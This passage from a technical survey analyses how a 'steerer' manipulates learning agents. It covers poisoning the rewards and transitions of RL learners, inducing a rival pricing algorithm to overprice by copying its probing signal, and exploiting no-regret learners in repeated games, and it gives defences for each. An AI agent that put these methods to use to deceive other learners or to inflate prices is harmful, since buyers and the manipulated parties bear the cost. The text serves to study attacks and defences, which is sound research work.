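$$\bar P(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\delta_{s,a})\,P(s'\mid s,a)+\frac{\delta_{s,a}}{m_{s,a}},$$

where $m_{s,a}$ is the number of possible next states. The steerer also changes the rewards, and searches for the smallest combination that gives the target its margin.

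The main obstacle is estimating the gradient without bias. If the steerer penalised violations of the Bellman equation, the gradient would contain a product of two transition probabilities. An unbiased estimate would need two independent next states from the same state and action, but a live environment supplies only one. Li and colleagues therefore treat the altered rewards as the solution of a lower-level problem. The Bellman equation gives this solution explicitly, and they then follow estimated gradients. They tested the method in a maze.

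This steerer can adjust the transitions through only one number per action, and can only make them more random. If an action has a single possible outcome, the steerer can't change its transition. The objective also doesn't protect target actions, so the steerer may have to keep altering feedback after the learner complies.

Some steerers can't falsify feedback. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the steerer acts in the same environment as the learner and influences it only through its own policy. Suppose the learner's action A normally gives a reward of 1.0 and B gives 0.6, but the steerer can block A, which reduces its reward to 0.4. If the steerer blocks A with probability $q$, A gives $1-0.6q$ on average, so B is better by at least 0.1 when $q$ is at least 5/6. If blocking only reduced A's reward to 0.7, A would always be better. Blocking would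 also fail if it reduced both rewards equally. A steerer that falsifies rewards can adjust each one separately, but here a single policy affects all of the learner's options.

### What the learner can do

One defence is to enforce a known range of rewards. In the noisy two-state example, the steerer leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged and makes staying give $-0.105$. If the learner knows that rewards are never negative and treats lower ones as 0, staying looks no worse than moving. The steerer can still get its margin of 0.1, but only by raising the reward for moving by about 0.105 at every step for as long as it steers the learner.

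Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions, which raises $\Delta_1$. Their bound on Q-values also limits the damage when the target is reachable. If every Q-value is within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the truth, the learner's preferred action is at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the best one, and the total loss in discounted reward is at most $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma=0.9$, $\Delta=0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 2, and the maximum discounted reward is 10.

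Banihashem and colleagues proposed a worst-case defence against minimal edits, but it is of little use against a steerer that leaves target actions alone. Such a steerer only lowers the rewards of other actions, so the worst case is that no rewards were lowered, and the best policy in that case is the target itself.

A learner could instead minimise its worst-case regret. In the two-state example, suppose it knows that rewards never exceed 1 and suspects that someone has lowered the reward for staying. It observes a reward of $-0.105$, but the true value could be anything from there up to 1. If it stays 90% of the time, it loses at most about 0.095 per step, whether or not the reward was lowered. If it follows the target, it could lose 1 per step.

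Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues mention several learners designed to tolerate a bounded amount of manipulation. Such a learner must give up some reward even when nobody interferes. Suppose it has to tolerate reward changes totaling up to $C$, and action B looks worse than A by $g$ after $n$ trials of B. B could really be better by $g$ if a steerer has lowered its reward by $2g$ each time, or $2gn$ in total. To rule this out, the learner has to try B at least $C/(2g)$ times. If nobody has interfered, each trial loses $g$, so the learner loses about $C/2$ in reward however large the gap is. It loses this much for each action that looks inferior.

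In return, a steerer needs a budget larger than $C$ to hide a better action. If $C$ grows more slowly than the training time, the learner's average loss from the extra trials still goes to zero. A steerer whose budget grows in proportion to the training time can overcome this protection, unless the learner accepts an average loss that does not go to zero.

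## Inducing a rival firm to set the wrong price

A steerer that can't falsify feedback may still influence a learner through its own actions. Suppose a firm learns what to charge by changing its price slightly and watching its profit. Its profit also depends on what its competitor charges, so a competitor that moves its own price at the same moments can lead the firm to the wrong conclusion, even though every number the firm sees is accurate, as with the intruder in the control problem. *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tang, Javed and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of steering.

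### Finding a price without a model

Firm 1 is the learner and firm 2 the steerer. They charge prices $x_1$ and $x_2$ for competing products, and buyers want $S_d$ units in total. The firms' sales are

$$s_2=\frac{x_1-x_2}{p},\qquad s_1=S_d-s_2,$$

where $p$ measures how strongly buyers prefer firm 1's product. Each unit costs firm $i$ an amount $m_i$, so its profit is $\pi_i=s_i(x_i-m_i)$. The prices form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither firm can raise its profit by changing its own price alone.

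Neither firm knows these formulas. Each can still find its equilibrium price by adding a small oscillation to a base price $u_i$ and correlating the oscillation with its profit:

$$x_i=u_i+a\sin(\omega_it),\qquad \frac{du_i}{dt}=\frac{2k}{a}\,\pi_i\sin(\omega_it).$$

Each firm raises its base price if its profit tends to be higher when the oscillation is up, and lowers it if its profit tends to be lower. The firms use different frequencies so that each can separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its competitor's.

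### Copying the oscillation

A steerer that knows firm 1's oscillation adds a copy of it to its own price:

$$x_2=u_2+a\big(\sin(\omega_2t)+\delta\sin(\omega_1t)\big).$$

The number $\delta$ is the strength of the deception. For a small amplitude $a$, firm 1's profit is approximately

$$\pi_1(u)+a\sin(\omega_1t)\,\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_1}+a\big(\sin(\omega_2t)+\delta\sin(\omega_1t)\big)\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_2}.$$

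Firm 1 multiplies this by $\frac{2k}{a}\sin(\omega_1t)$. Over time $\sin(\omega_1t)$ averages to 0, and so does its product with $\sin(\omega_2t)$, while $\sin^2(\omega_1t)$ averages to one half. What remains is

$$\frac{du_1}{dt}=k\left(\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_1}+\delta\,\frac{\partial\pi_1}{\partial x_2}\right),\qquad \frac{du_2}{dt}=k\,\frac{\partial\pi_2}{\partial x_2}.$$

Firm 2 still learns its true profit slope, because it correlates its profit with its own frequency. Firm 1's estimate contains an extra term for the effect of firm 2's price.

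A *deceptive Nash equilibrium* is a pair of base prices at which both expressions are zero and to which the averaged learning process returns after a small disturbance. It is often a true Nash equilibrium of a different game. Here, that game replaces firm 1's sales with

$$\tilde s_1=s_1+\frac{\delta}{2p}(x_1-m_1).$$

Whenever firm 1 tries a higher price, firm 2 raises its own price at the same moment by $\delta$ times as much, so firm 1 loses fewer buyers. Firm 1 therefore behaves as if its buyers cared less about price than they do.

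### The two-firm market in numbers

Tang, Javed and colleagues use $S_d=100$, $p=0.2$ and costs of 30 for both firms. Without deception, the profit slopes are zero when

$$250-10x_1+5x_2=0,\qquad 150+5x_1-10x_2=0,$$

so $x_1=43.33$ and $x_2=36.67$. The paper's general formula gives the same prices, though a figure caption prints 50 for firm 1. Firm 1 earns 889 and firm 2 earns 222.

With deception, the first equation gains the term $5\delta(x_1-30)$. At the undisturbed prices and $\delta=0.7929$, firm 1 estimates that raising its price by 1 would add about 53 to its profit, when the true slope is zero. It raises its price, firm 2 follows, and the learning process settles at

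$$x_1=30+\frac{40}{3-2\delta},\qquad x_2=30+\frac{20}{3-2\delta}.$$

| Strength $\delta$ | Price, firm 1 | Price, firm 2 | Sales, firm 1 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 | Buyers pay in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.33 | 36.67 | 66.7 | 889 | 222 | 4,111 |
| 0.5 | 50.00 | 40.00 | 50.0 | 1,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| 0.75 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 33.3 | 889 | 889 | 4,778 |
| 0.7929 | 58.28 | 44.14 | 29.3 | 828 | 1,000 | 4,828 |
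| 1 | 70.00 | 50.00 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

At $\delta=0.7929$, firm 2 earns four and a half times its undisturbed profit. If firm 2 instead committed to a price and firm 1 responded correctly, it could earn at most 250.

For any strength between 0 and 0.75, firm 1 also earns more than before. Tang, Javed and colleagues call this *benevolent deception*, though it is benevolent only towards firm 1. Total demand is fixed, so both firms' extra profit comes from buyers, who pay more for the same 100 units. A firm whose profit has risen also has little reason to look for manipulation.

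The averaged learning process is stable when both eigenvalues of

$$\begin{pmatrix}10-5\delta&-5\\-5&10\end{pmatrix}$$

have positive real parts. The determinant is $75-50\delta$, so this requires $\delta<1.5$. The limit also follows from how the firms respond to each other. Firm 2 raises its price by 0.5 for every 1 that firm 1 adds, and a deceived firm 1 raises its own by $1/(2-\delta)$ for every 1 that firm 2 adds. At $\delta=1.5$ that response is 2, so each round of increases is as large as the last and prices never settle.

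### Can the steerer earn any profit it likes?

Tang, Javed and colleagues conclude that a greedy firm can attain any positive profit in this market, since firm 2's profit grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.5. The conclusion follows from the equations but does not hold in a real market. Raising firm 1's price by 1 actually reduces its sales by 5, but in its trials sales fall by only $5(1-\delta)$. At $\delta=1$, a higher price seems not to reduce sales, so firm 1 keeps raising its price until it has no buyers left.

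When $\delta$ is above 1, the model gives firm 1 negative sales. At $\delta=1.25$, for example, firm 1 sells $-100$ units and firm 2 sells 200 to buyers who want only 100. In the range where the linear model makes sense, firm 2's profit therefore stays at or below 2,000, which is still nine times what it earned before.

In other games, even the equations limit how much the steerer can gain. In one of the paper's examples, two players minimise quadratic costs, and the steerer's cost is 0.5 without deception. As the strength of the deception, $\delta$, increases, that cost falls to a minimum of $-4.83$ at $\delta=5/9$ and then rises, while the learning process stays stable up to $\delta=5/3$. A steerer who kept increasing $\delta$ in search of a cost of $-5$ would never reach it and would eventually make the learning process unstable.

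### Letting observed profit set the strength

The steerer doesn't need to know the demand function to choose $\delta$. It can pick a target profit $\pi_2^{\text{ref}}$ and adjust the strength with an *integral controller*:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\varepsilon\,(\pi_2^{\text{ref}}-\pi_2),\qquad\varepsilon>0.$$

The strength keeps increasing while profit is below the target, and stops changing only when profit equals the target. For a target of 1,000, that happens at $\delta=0.7929$.

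A target is *attainable* if some strength of deception produces it at a stable deceptive equilibrium where the controller is also stable. In the duopoly, the controller is stable because more deception always increases firm 2's profit.

For attainable targets, Tang, Javed and colleagues prove that the prices and the strength converge exponentially to a small neighbourhood of the intended point. Its size is of order $a+1/\omega$, where $\omega$ scales all the frequencies. A small enough $\varepsilon$ has to be chosen first, then a small enough $a$ for that $\varepsilon$, then a large enough $\omega$ for both. Prices then settle before the strength has changed much, and the oscillation is so fast that only its average effect matters. The theorem assumes that undisturbed learning would converge to a unique equilibrium. It is also local, so the prices and the strength must start close enough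 to where they will end up, and it gives no bound on how close.

The separation is extreme in the simulation, which uses frequencies above 7,000 and $k=0.03$. Without deception, each firm completes about 8,000 oscillations in the time it takes to close 63% of a gap between its price and the equilibrium. If that took a year, each firm would have to oscillate its price about once an hour and measure profit throughout.

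In the simulation, however, the controller is fast. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ it would correct errors about 35 times as fast as the prices settle near the target, so it overshoots. Linearising the three averaged equations gives an oscillation in which each swing is about 38% as large as the one before. The oscillation dies out because the linearised equations are stable for every positive $\varepsilon$ when both firms have the same unit cost. Tang, Javed and colleagues also give a second-order controller that responds partly to the current error and removes most of the swings, which might otherwise alert firm 1.

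### When both firms deceive

Firm 1 may know firm 2's oscillation too. If firm 1 copies it with strength $\delta_1$ and firm 2 copies firm 1's with strength $\delta_2$, the averaged prices are stable when

$$(2-\delta_1)(2-\delta_2)>1,$$

provided both strengths are below 2. In the paper's example, firm 1 aims for a profit of 1,200 and firm 2 for 1,800. The controllers settle at $\delta_1=0.459$ and $\delta_2=0.848$, with prices of about 70 and 56.

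Both firms then earn much more than in the undisturbed equilibrium, and their combined profit rises from 1,111 to 3,000. The outcome resembles collusion because each firm has made the other underestimate how many buyers it would lose by raising its price, but the firms have not agreed to anything. The two controllers affect each other, so they can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. In the example, firm 2's controller has half the gain of firm 1's.

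### Games in which copying has no effect

The steerer adds $\delta\,\partial\pi_1/\partial x_2$ to the learner's estimated slope. If this term is always a multiple of the true slope, the sum is zero at the same prices as before. Tang, Javed and colleagues give an example in which the learner's cost has the slopes

$$3x_1+x_2+7\quad\text{and}\quad x_1+\tfrac13x_2+\tfrac73$$

in its own action and the steerer's. The second is a third of the first, so deception only multiplies the learner's estimate by $1+\delta/3$. If the constant in the second slope is $\tfrac43$ instead, the game has the same Nash equilibrium but the steerer can move it.

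Such immunity requires an exact relation between coefficients, so a game is unlikely to have it by chance. No choice of $p$ produces it in the duopoly. An interior equilibrium needs only a weaker condition, which is that the steerer's action has no first-order effect on the learner's payoff at that equilibrium. In the duopoly this effect is $5(x_1-30)$, which is zero only if firm 1 sells at cost, so any firm that earns a margin in this market is vulnerable.

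In games that are not quadratic, deception can also create additional equilibria, and the steerer may then end up at one it didn't intend.

### More firms and restricted movement

Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Deception in Oligopoly Games via Adaptive Nash Seeking Systems*, extend the duopoly to any number of firms. Each product $k$ has a *resistance* $R_k$, and buyers like it better the lower $R_k$ is. A deceived firm $i$ behaves as if the total appeal of its competitors were

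$$\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{1}{R_k}-\sum_{k\in\mathcal K_i}\frac{\delta_k}{R_k},$$

where $\mathcal K_i$ is the set of firms deceiving it. A firm with a more appealing product therefore has more influence at the same strength. At $\delta_k=1$, firm $i$ ignores the appeal of product $k$ completely, which is what happened in the duopoly when firm 1 priced itself out of the market.

The prices are always stable if the vector of all the strengths has length below 1. The earlier theory guaranteed stability only in some range around zero, of unspecified size. Firms may also use different amplitudes and learning rates here, but a steerer then has to know its rival's amplitude as well as its frequency.

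Abdelgalil, Krstic and Poveda (2026), in *Non-Holonomic Gradient Play*, consider agents that can move only in certain directions, which depend on where they are. A wheeled robot, for example, can't move sideways. The steerer adds a multiple $\gamma$ of the learner's control signal to its own. The learner's signal, which used to move the joint state in direction $f_2$, now moves it in direction $f_2+\gamma f_1$, where $f_1$ is the steerer's direction. The learner still estimates how its payoff changes with its signal, but that signal now moves the steerer too.

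If the undisturbed equilibrium is stable, it shifts smoothly and stays stable for small enough $\gamma$. To first order, the shift is

$$-\gamma\,\big(\text{slope of the learner's payoff along }f_1\big)\,A^{-1}f_2,$$

where $A$ is the matrix of the linearised learning process. If the learner's payoff is flat along $f_1$ at the equilibrium, a small $\gamma$ has no first-order effect.

In one example, the joint state is a point on a sphere and the equilibrium without deception is the north pole. Deception moves this equilibrium away from the pole by an angle whose tangent is $\gamma$, but leaves it stable for every $\gamma$. The steerer gains the most at $\gamma=1$, where the angle is 45°. Its payoff is 0.41 higher than at the pole, and the learner's is 0.29 lower. Mutual deception is riskier in this setting because, if each agent can move the state in one direction and the product of their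 deception strengths is 1, the two altered directions are parallel and the agents together can no longer move the state in every direction.

### Learning the rival's signal

To steer firm 1, firm 2 needs to know the oscillation in firm 1's price, which may be easy if prices are public. Firm 2 can subtract a running average from firm 1's posted price to isolate the oscillation, then copy it. Even if firm 1's price were private, firm 2's profit would fluctuate at the same frequency, because firm 2's sales depend on firm 1's price.

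The timing of the copy matters more than its exact size. Tang, Javed and colleagues find that a phase error of $\phi$ changes the effective strength from $\delta$ to $\delta\cos\phi$. An error of 60° halves the effect, which the controller can offset by doubling $\delta$. An error of 90° removes the effect. Between 90° and 180° the sign is reversed, so a positive $\delta$ makes firm 1 cut its price. The controller would respond to the falling profit by increasing $\delta$, which would reduce profit further and move both prices towards cost.

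A small error in the steerer's estimate of Firm 1's frequency eventually becomes a large error in phase. At the frequencies in the simulation, an error of one part in ten thousand takes the phase through a full cycle every eight time units, about as long as the prices take to adjust, so the deception would keep reversing itself. Firm 1 can therefore protect itself by changing its frequency from time to time, though each change works only until the steerer identifies the new frequency.

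### Random signals

Firm 1 could also use a random signal, which a steerer can't predict from a known frequency. Tang, Krstic and Poveda (2025), in *Stochastic Real-Time Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Games with Quadratic Payoffs*, show that the deception still works if the steerer can measure the signal in real time. They leave open how the steerer would measure it.

They test this on the quadratic game in which the steerer's lowest possible cost was $-4.83$. With a target of $-2$, the steerer settles at a strength of about 0.2, and the learner's cost rises from $-1$ to about $-0.06$. Their formula guarantees stability for strengths up to 1/3 in this game, well below the actual limit of 5/3.

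A late measurement is much less useful to the steerer. In this example, the correlation between the learner's current signal and its signal 0.0005 time units earlier is 37%. A steerer with that delay would need nearly three times the strength to have the same effect.

The copy doesn't have to be accurate, however. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) study players who act in rounds. In each round, the learner draws a random direction $\mu_1$ of length 1, tries the action $x_1+r\mu_1$ for a small radius $r$, and uses the resulting cost $J_1$ to estimate its gradient. The steerer receives a leaked signal

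$$\Theta=\Lambda\mu_1+w,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a random distortion and $w$ is noise, both independent of $\mu_1$ given what has happened so far. It adds $cr\Theta$ to its own action. On average, the learner's estimate is then

$$\nabla_1J_1+c\,\Gamma^\top\nabla_2J_1,$$

plus an error of order $r$, where $\Gamma$ is the average of $\Lambda$. The noise has dropped out because it's unrelated to $\mu_1$. If the leak occurs in only a fraction of rounds, $\Gamma$ shrinks by that fraction, and the steerer can compensate with a larger $c$ as long as the game stays stable.

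The test was a game in which each player divides its demand between two resources. The steerer received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds and used $c=0.8$, so the average effective strength was 0.6. The steerer's cost at equilibrium fell from $-8.11$ to about $-9.26$, while the learner's rose from $-4.44$ to about $-3.7$.

The guarantee is stronger than in the original work because it covers every permitted starting point. For suitable step sizes, the expected squared distance from the deceptive equilibrium after $k$ rounds is at most

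$$\frac{M}{r^2k}+Rr^2$$

for constants $M$ and $R$. A larger $c$ makes both constants worse, so a steerer that wants a larger shift may have to wait longer for it and accept less precision.

### What the rival can do

The bias depends only on the correlation between the leaked signal and the direction the learner uses in that round. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda tested three ways of removing this correlation: delaying the leaked signal by one round, randomly reversing the learner's direction after the leak, and drawing a new direction after the leak. All three restored the ordinary Nash equilibrium in their simulations. They regard removing the correlation as more reliable than relying on the game's immunity, which depends on where the equilibrium is.

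Reversing or redrawing the direction works only if the leak comes before firm 1 acts. If the steerer can see firm 1's posted price and still change its own before customers buy, it sees the final direction, however firm 1 chose it. Firm 1 would then need to hide its price until both firms had committed to theirs.

Another possibility is for firm 1 to use its competitor's price. The average of $\frac{2}{a}x_2\sin(\omega_1t)$ over many oscillations is $\delta$, so firm 1 could detect the copying and measure its strength. It could also regress its profit on both prices instead of only its own. Firm 2's price still contains the oscillation firm 2 needs for its own learning, so the two prices aren't perfectly correlated. With enough accurate data, the regression would separate their effects and recover the true slope of firm 1's profit, whatever the value of $\delta$.

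## Steering an opponent through one's own play

A deceptive firm needs to know the signal that its rival adds to its price. In a repeated game, the steerer doesn't need such a signal, because its ordinary moves are the learner's training data. Two players play the same game for $T$ rounds, and the learner adjusts its play to the payoffs it has seen. The steerer chooses only how often and in what order to play each of its moves, and falsifies nothing.

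### What the learner guarantees itself

Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the actions of the steerer and the learner in round $t$, and $u_L$ the learner's payoff. The learner's *regret* compares its total with that of the best single action in hindsight:

$$R(T)=\max_b\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_L(a_t,b)-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big].$$

A *no-regret learner* keeps the expected value of $R(T)/T$ close to zero in long games, whatever the other player does. One popular method, exponential weights, plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total payoff so far. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, with $k$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the method's average regret is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

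*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It asks how much the learner would have earned by replacing each of its actions with another, for instance by playing C wherever it played A and B wherever it played C:

$$R_{\text{swap}}(T)=\max_f\sum_{t=1}^T\big[u_L(a_t,f(b_t))-u_L(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $f$ assigns a replacement to every action. A learner with low swap regret also has low regret, since $f$ may assign the same replacement to all of them.

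A *mean-based* learner almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is clearly lower than another's. Exponential weights and many other standard methods are mean-based. Such learners are easy to predict because their next move depends on little more than each action's running total.

### Steady play earns the Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value $V$ is the most that a steerer can earn per round by committing to one mix of actions, if the learner best-responds and breaks ties in the steerer's favour. Take a small game from Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, in which the first number in each cell is the steerer's payoff and the second is the learner's:

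| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 0.1, 1 |

A steerer that always plays Bottom earns 0.1 per round, because the learner replies with Right. If it plays Top and Bottom equally often, the learner is indifferent, and the steerer earns 0.5 when the learner picks Left. No other mix does better, so $V=0.5$.

The learner may break the tie the wrong way, so the steerer plays Top with probability $0.5+\delta$. Left now beats Right by $2\delta$ on average. Each round of Right adds $2\delta$ to the learner's expected regret, and a learner whose regret is at most $R$ therefore plays Right at most $R/(2\delta)$ times on average. The steerer gives up $\delta$ in every round and at most another 0.5 in each round of Right. Its total loss, compared with earning 0.5 throughout, is at most

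$$\delta T+\frac{R}{4\delta},$$

which is smallest at $\delta=\sqrt{R/(4T)}$, where it equals $\sqrt{RT}$. Over a million rounds against a learner with a regret of 1,000, the steerer loses at most about 31,600 and earns at least 0.468 per round.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove the general result in the same way. Let $\alpha$ be the steerer's Stackelberg mix and $b$ the learner's reply. They assume that no mix of the learner's other actions does at least as well as $b$ against everything the steerer can play. A result in linear algebra called Farkas's lemma then guarantees a mix $\alpha'$ against which $b$ beats every alternative by some $\kappa>0$. The steerer plays $(1-\delta)\alpha+\delta\alpha'$ in every round, so $b$ wins by at least $\delta\kappa$. With payoffs between $-1$ and 1, the steerer's expected total is at least

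$$VT-2\delta T-\frac{2R(T)}{\delta\kappa}.$$

The last term grows more slowly than $T$, so the average comes within $2\delta$ of $V$ in the long run, and the steerer can make $\delta$ as small as it likes. The steerer needs to know the learner's payoffs but not its algorithm.

### Leading a mean-based learner further

A steerer that changes its play over time can sometimes earn more than $V$. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number:

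| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, $\varepsilon$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The steerer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, but a learner that expects Bottom prefers Mid. Suppose the steerer commits to playing Top with probability $p$. If $p$ is below one half, the learner picks Mid and the steerer earns −2. If $p$ is between one half and $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, the learner picks Right and the steerer earns $2-4p$, which is at most 0. If $p$ is higher still, the learner picks Left and the steerer earns 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

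Instead of mixing, the steerer plays Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Let $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $T=1{,}000$, and let the learner always pick the action with the highest total so far. These are the totals each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner then plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
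| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | end of game |

Apart from the opening tie, the learner plays Left for 550 rounds and the steerer earns nothing. In the last 450 rounds the learner plays Right against Bottom, which gives the steerer $2\times450=900$, an average of 0.9 over all 1,000 rounds. Mid is the better reply in these rounds, but because of its losses in the first half, its total payoff catches up with Right's only as the game ends. The steerer's average approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

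The learner's total is 0, the same as the best fixed action's, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 1 more in each of the last 450 rounds by playing Mid instead of Right. A learner using exponential weights switches more gradually, but the steerer's loss from this becomes negligible in a long game.

### Why low swap regret caps the steerer

In the rounds where a learner with no swap regret played $b$, the steerer used its actions in proportions that form a mix $\alpha^b$. The action $b$ must be a best response to $\alpha^b$, since otherwise the learner would have done better by replacing it in those rounds. The steerer could therefore have committed to $\alpha^b$ from the start and received the reply $b$, so its average payoff in these rounds was at most $V$. The same bound holds for every action the learner played, and hence for the whole game.

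In practice, swap regret is small but not zero. Deng and colleagues' proof treats the learner's loss from a wrong reply as a fixed amount, although this loss can shrink as the game gets longer. Hartline's proof avoids this problem by showing that the steerer's average payoff is at most $V+Cr$, where $r$ is the learner's average swap regret and $C$ depends only on the game.

The two-phase plan fails against such a learner because the learner judges each action by the rounds in which it played that action. When it moves from Left to Right, it starts a new record for Right. Every entry in that record comes from a round in which the other player chose Bottom, so Mid looks better almost immediately.

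A learner with two actions doesn't need this extra protection. The gain from always exchanging the two actions equals the gain from always playing the first plus the gain from always playing the second. If neither of those changes raises its payoff, exchanging the actions doesn't either, so low regret implies low swap regret. The steerer also can't get more than $V$ in games where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, because anything beyond $V$ would come out of the learner's guaranteed share.

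*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm without low swap regret, there is a game in which a steerer earns more than $V$ by an amount proportional to $T$. The proof takes a sequence of payoffs on which the algorithm has high swap regret and builds a game in which the steerer can produce that sequence.

### What the protection costs

The standard method for achieving low swap regret, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, runs $k$ copies of a no-regret algorithm, one for each action. Copy $a$ learns what to play in place of action $a$, and receives each round's payoffs scaled by the probability that the learner plays $a$. The copies' recommendations form the rows of a matrix $M$, and the learner plays a mix $\alpha$ that satisfies $\alpha M=\alpha$. Drawing an action from $\alpha$ is then equivalent to drawing a copy from $\alpha$ and following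 its recommendation, so the copies' regret bounds add up to a bound on swap regret.

The average swap regret is then at most $2\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, so the learner needs $k$ times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With 100 actions, it takes about 184,000 rounds to get average regret down to 0.01 and about 18.4 million to get swap regret that low. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives a method whose number of rounds grows only with a power of $\log k$. The exponent grows in inverse proportion to the swap regret the learner will accept, so the method suits learners that have very many actions and don't need high precision.

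A steerer can still gain a lot by manipulating a learner with small swap regret. In an example from Hartline, the learner chooses between Left and Right. If the steerer plays Up, Left gives the steerer 1 and the learner 0, while Right gives the steerer 0 and the learner 0.01. If the steerer plays Down, both get 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner with an average swap regret of 0.005 may always play Left while the steerer plays Up half the time and earns 0.5 per round. The constant $C$ is 100 in this game, and no upper limit on $C$ holds for all games.

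Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, compare algorithms by how much the *learner* earns when a steerer plans against it. They show that another algorithm does at least as well as exponential weights against every steerer and much better against some. No such improvement exists for a learner with no swap regret. This is a stronger argument for the extra rounds needed to achieve no swap regret than the cap on the steerer's profit, since that profit matters to the learner only if it reduces the learner's own earnings.

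Hartline notes that, in games with private information or several stages, the guarantee requires stronger conditions than low swap regret. In one such game, a seller sets prices for a buyer whose value for the item varies. If the buyer's algorithm is mean-based, the seller can take the buyer's whole surplus and so earn more than an ordinary monopolist could.

A steerer can exploit several learners together even if each has low swap regret. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026), two learners are each rewarded for matching the steerer's choice of 0 or 1, and the steerer is rewarded when the learners disagree. Both learners run Blum and Mansour's method on the same data, so they use the same probabilities, but they draw their actions independently. If the steerer alternates between 0 and 1, the learners stay near even odds and disagree about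 half the time. If it mostly played 0, both learners would soon agree on 0.

More learners can also be worse for the steerer. The usual definition of its Stackelberg value with several learners assumes that they reply to its commitment with a Nash equilibrium, but no-regret learners may settle on something else. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the steerer earns less than this value. The steerer can instead guarantee a version of the value in which the learners' replies may be correlated.

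### Planning against a known learner

A steerer who knows both players' payoffs can easily find the best steady commitment. For each of the learner's actions, the steerer solves a linear program to find the mix of its own actions that gives it the highest payoff while making the learner's action a best response. It then picks the best of these mixes.

Finding the best plan that changes over time is much harder. Deng and colleagues express it as a control problem whose state is the learner's running totals, each divided by $T$. The learner's action depends only on which total is highest, so the state space divides into one region for each action. Each of the steerer's moves pushes the state in a known direction. In the example above, the state starts at $(0,0,0)$, moves to $(0.05,-0.5,0)$ and then to $(0,-0.45,0)$, where it crosses from the region for Left into the region for Right. It finishes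 at $(-0.45,0,0)$.

The search can drop one dimension because only the differences between totals matter. It can also ignore paths that turn inside a region, because a steerer who uses several mixes while the state stays in one region can replace them with their average and earn the same. Deng and colleagues conjecture that an optimal plan either needs at most as many steps as the learner has actions or repeats a cycle of at most that length, each time at the same scale or a larger one. But they couldn't say how to compute such a plan. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) reports that Assos and colleagues later proved the planning problem NP-hard in general games, even with full knowledge of the learner's payoffs.

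A steerer can avoid this difficulty by trying to match the best *fixed* learner strategy instead of the best sequence of strategies. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024) take this approach in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, treating the learner's current strategy as the state. If the steerer can move the learner to any nearby strategy in one round, and the steerer's loss is a convex function of the learner's strategy, its total shortfall over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$. Each round may require solving a non-convex problem, though this is easy for some kinds of learner. The method also works when the game changes from round to round.

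### When the steerer doesn't know the learner's payoffs

All of these plans depend on the learner's payoffs, which the learner may keep private. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove that a steerer can't always learn enough to earn the Stackelberg value if it knows only that its opponent is a no-regret learner.

The proof uses the two-by-two game above and a second game with the same payoffs for the steerer. In the second game, Right is always better for the learner, so the steerer's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1. Suppose a learner plays Right in every round of either game. A steerer that does well in the second game must play Bottom nearly all the time. It sees the same replies in the first game, so it plays the same way there and earns 0.1 when it could have earned 0.5. The learner has almost no regret in either game, because Right is the best reply to Bottom in both.

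Always playing Right isn't a no-regret algorithm, because it would fail in the first game if the steerer switched to Top for good. The learner therefore tracks how much the steerer has lost by straying from Bottom, and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the loss passes a threshold. The steerer learns nothing from a short experiment with Top, because its loss stays below the threshold, and it would lose too much in the second game if it experimented long enough to pass it. The learner has to know the steerer's payoffs and how fast the steerer's algorithm learns, so the theorem shows that such an opponent can exist, not that ordinary ones behave this way.

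Steering becomes possible again if the steerer knows something about how the learner updates. The steerer doesn't need to know the learner's exact payoffs, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to every entry in a row, leaves the learner's best responses unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the steerer first explores, then commits to a mixed strategy that keeps a safe distance from the estimated boundary between the learner's best responses.

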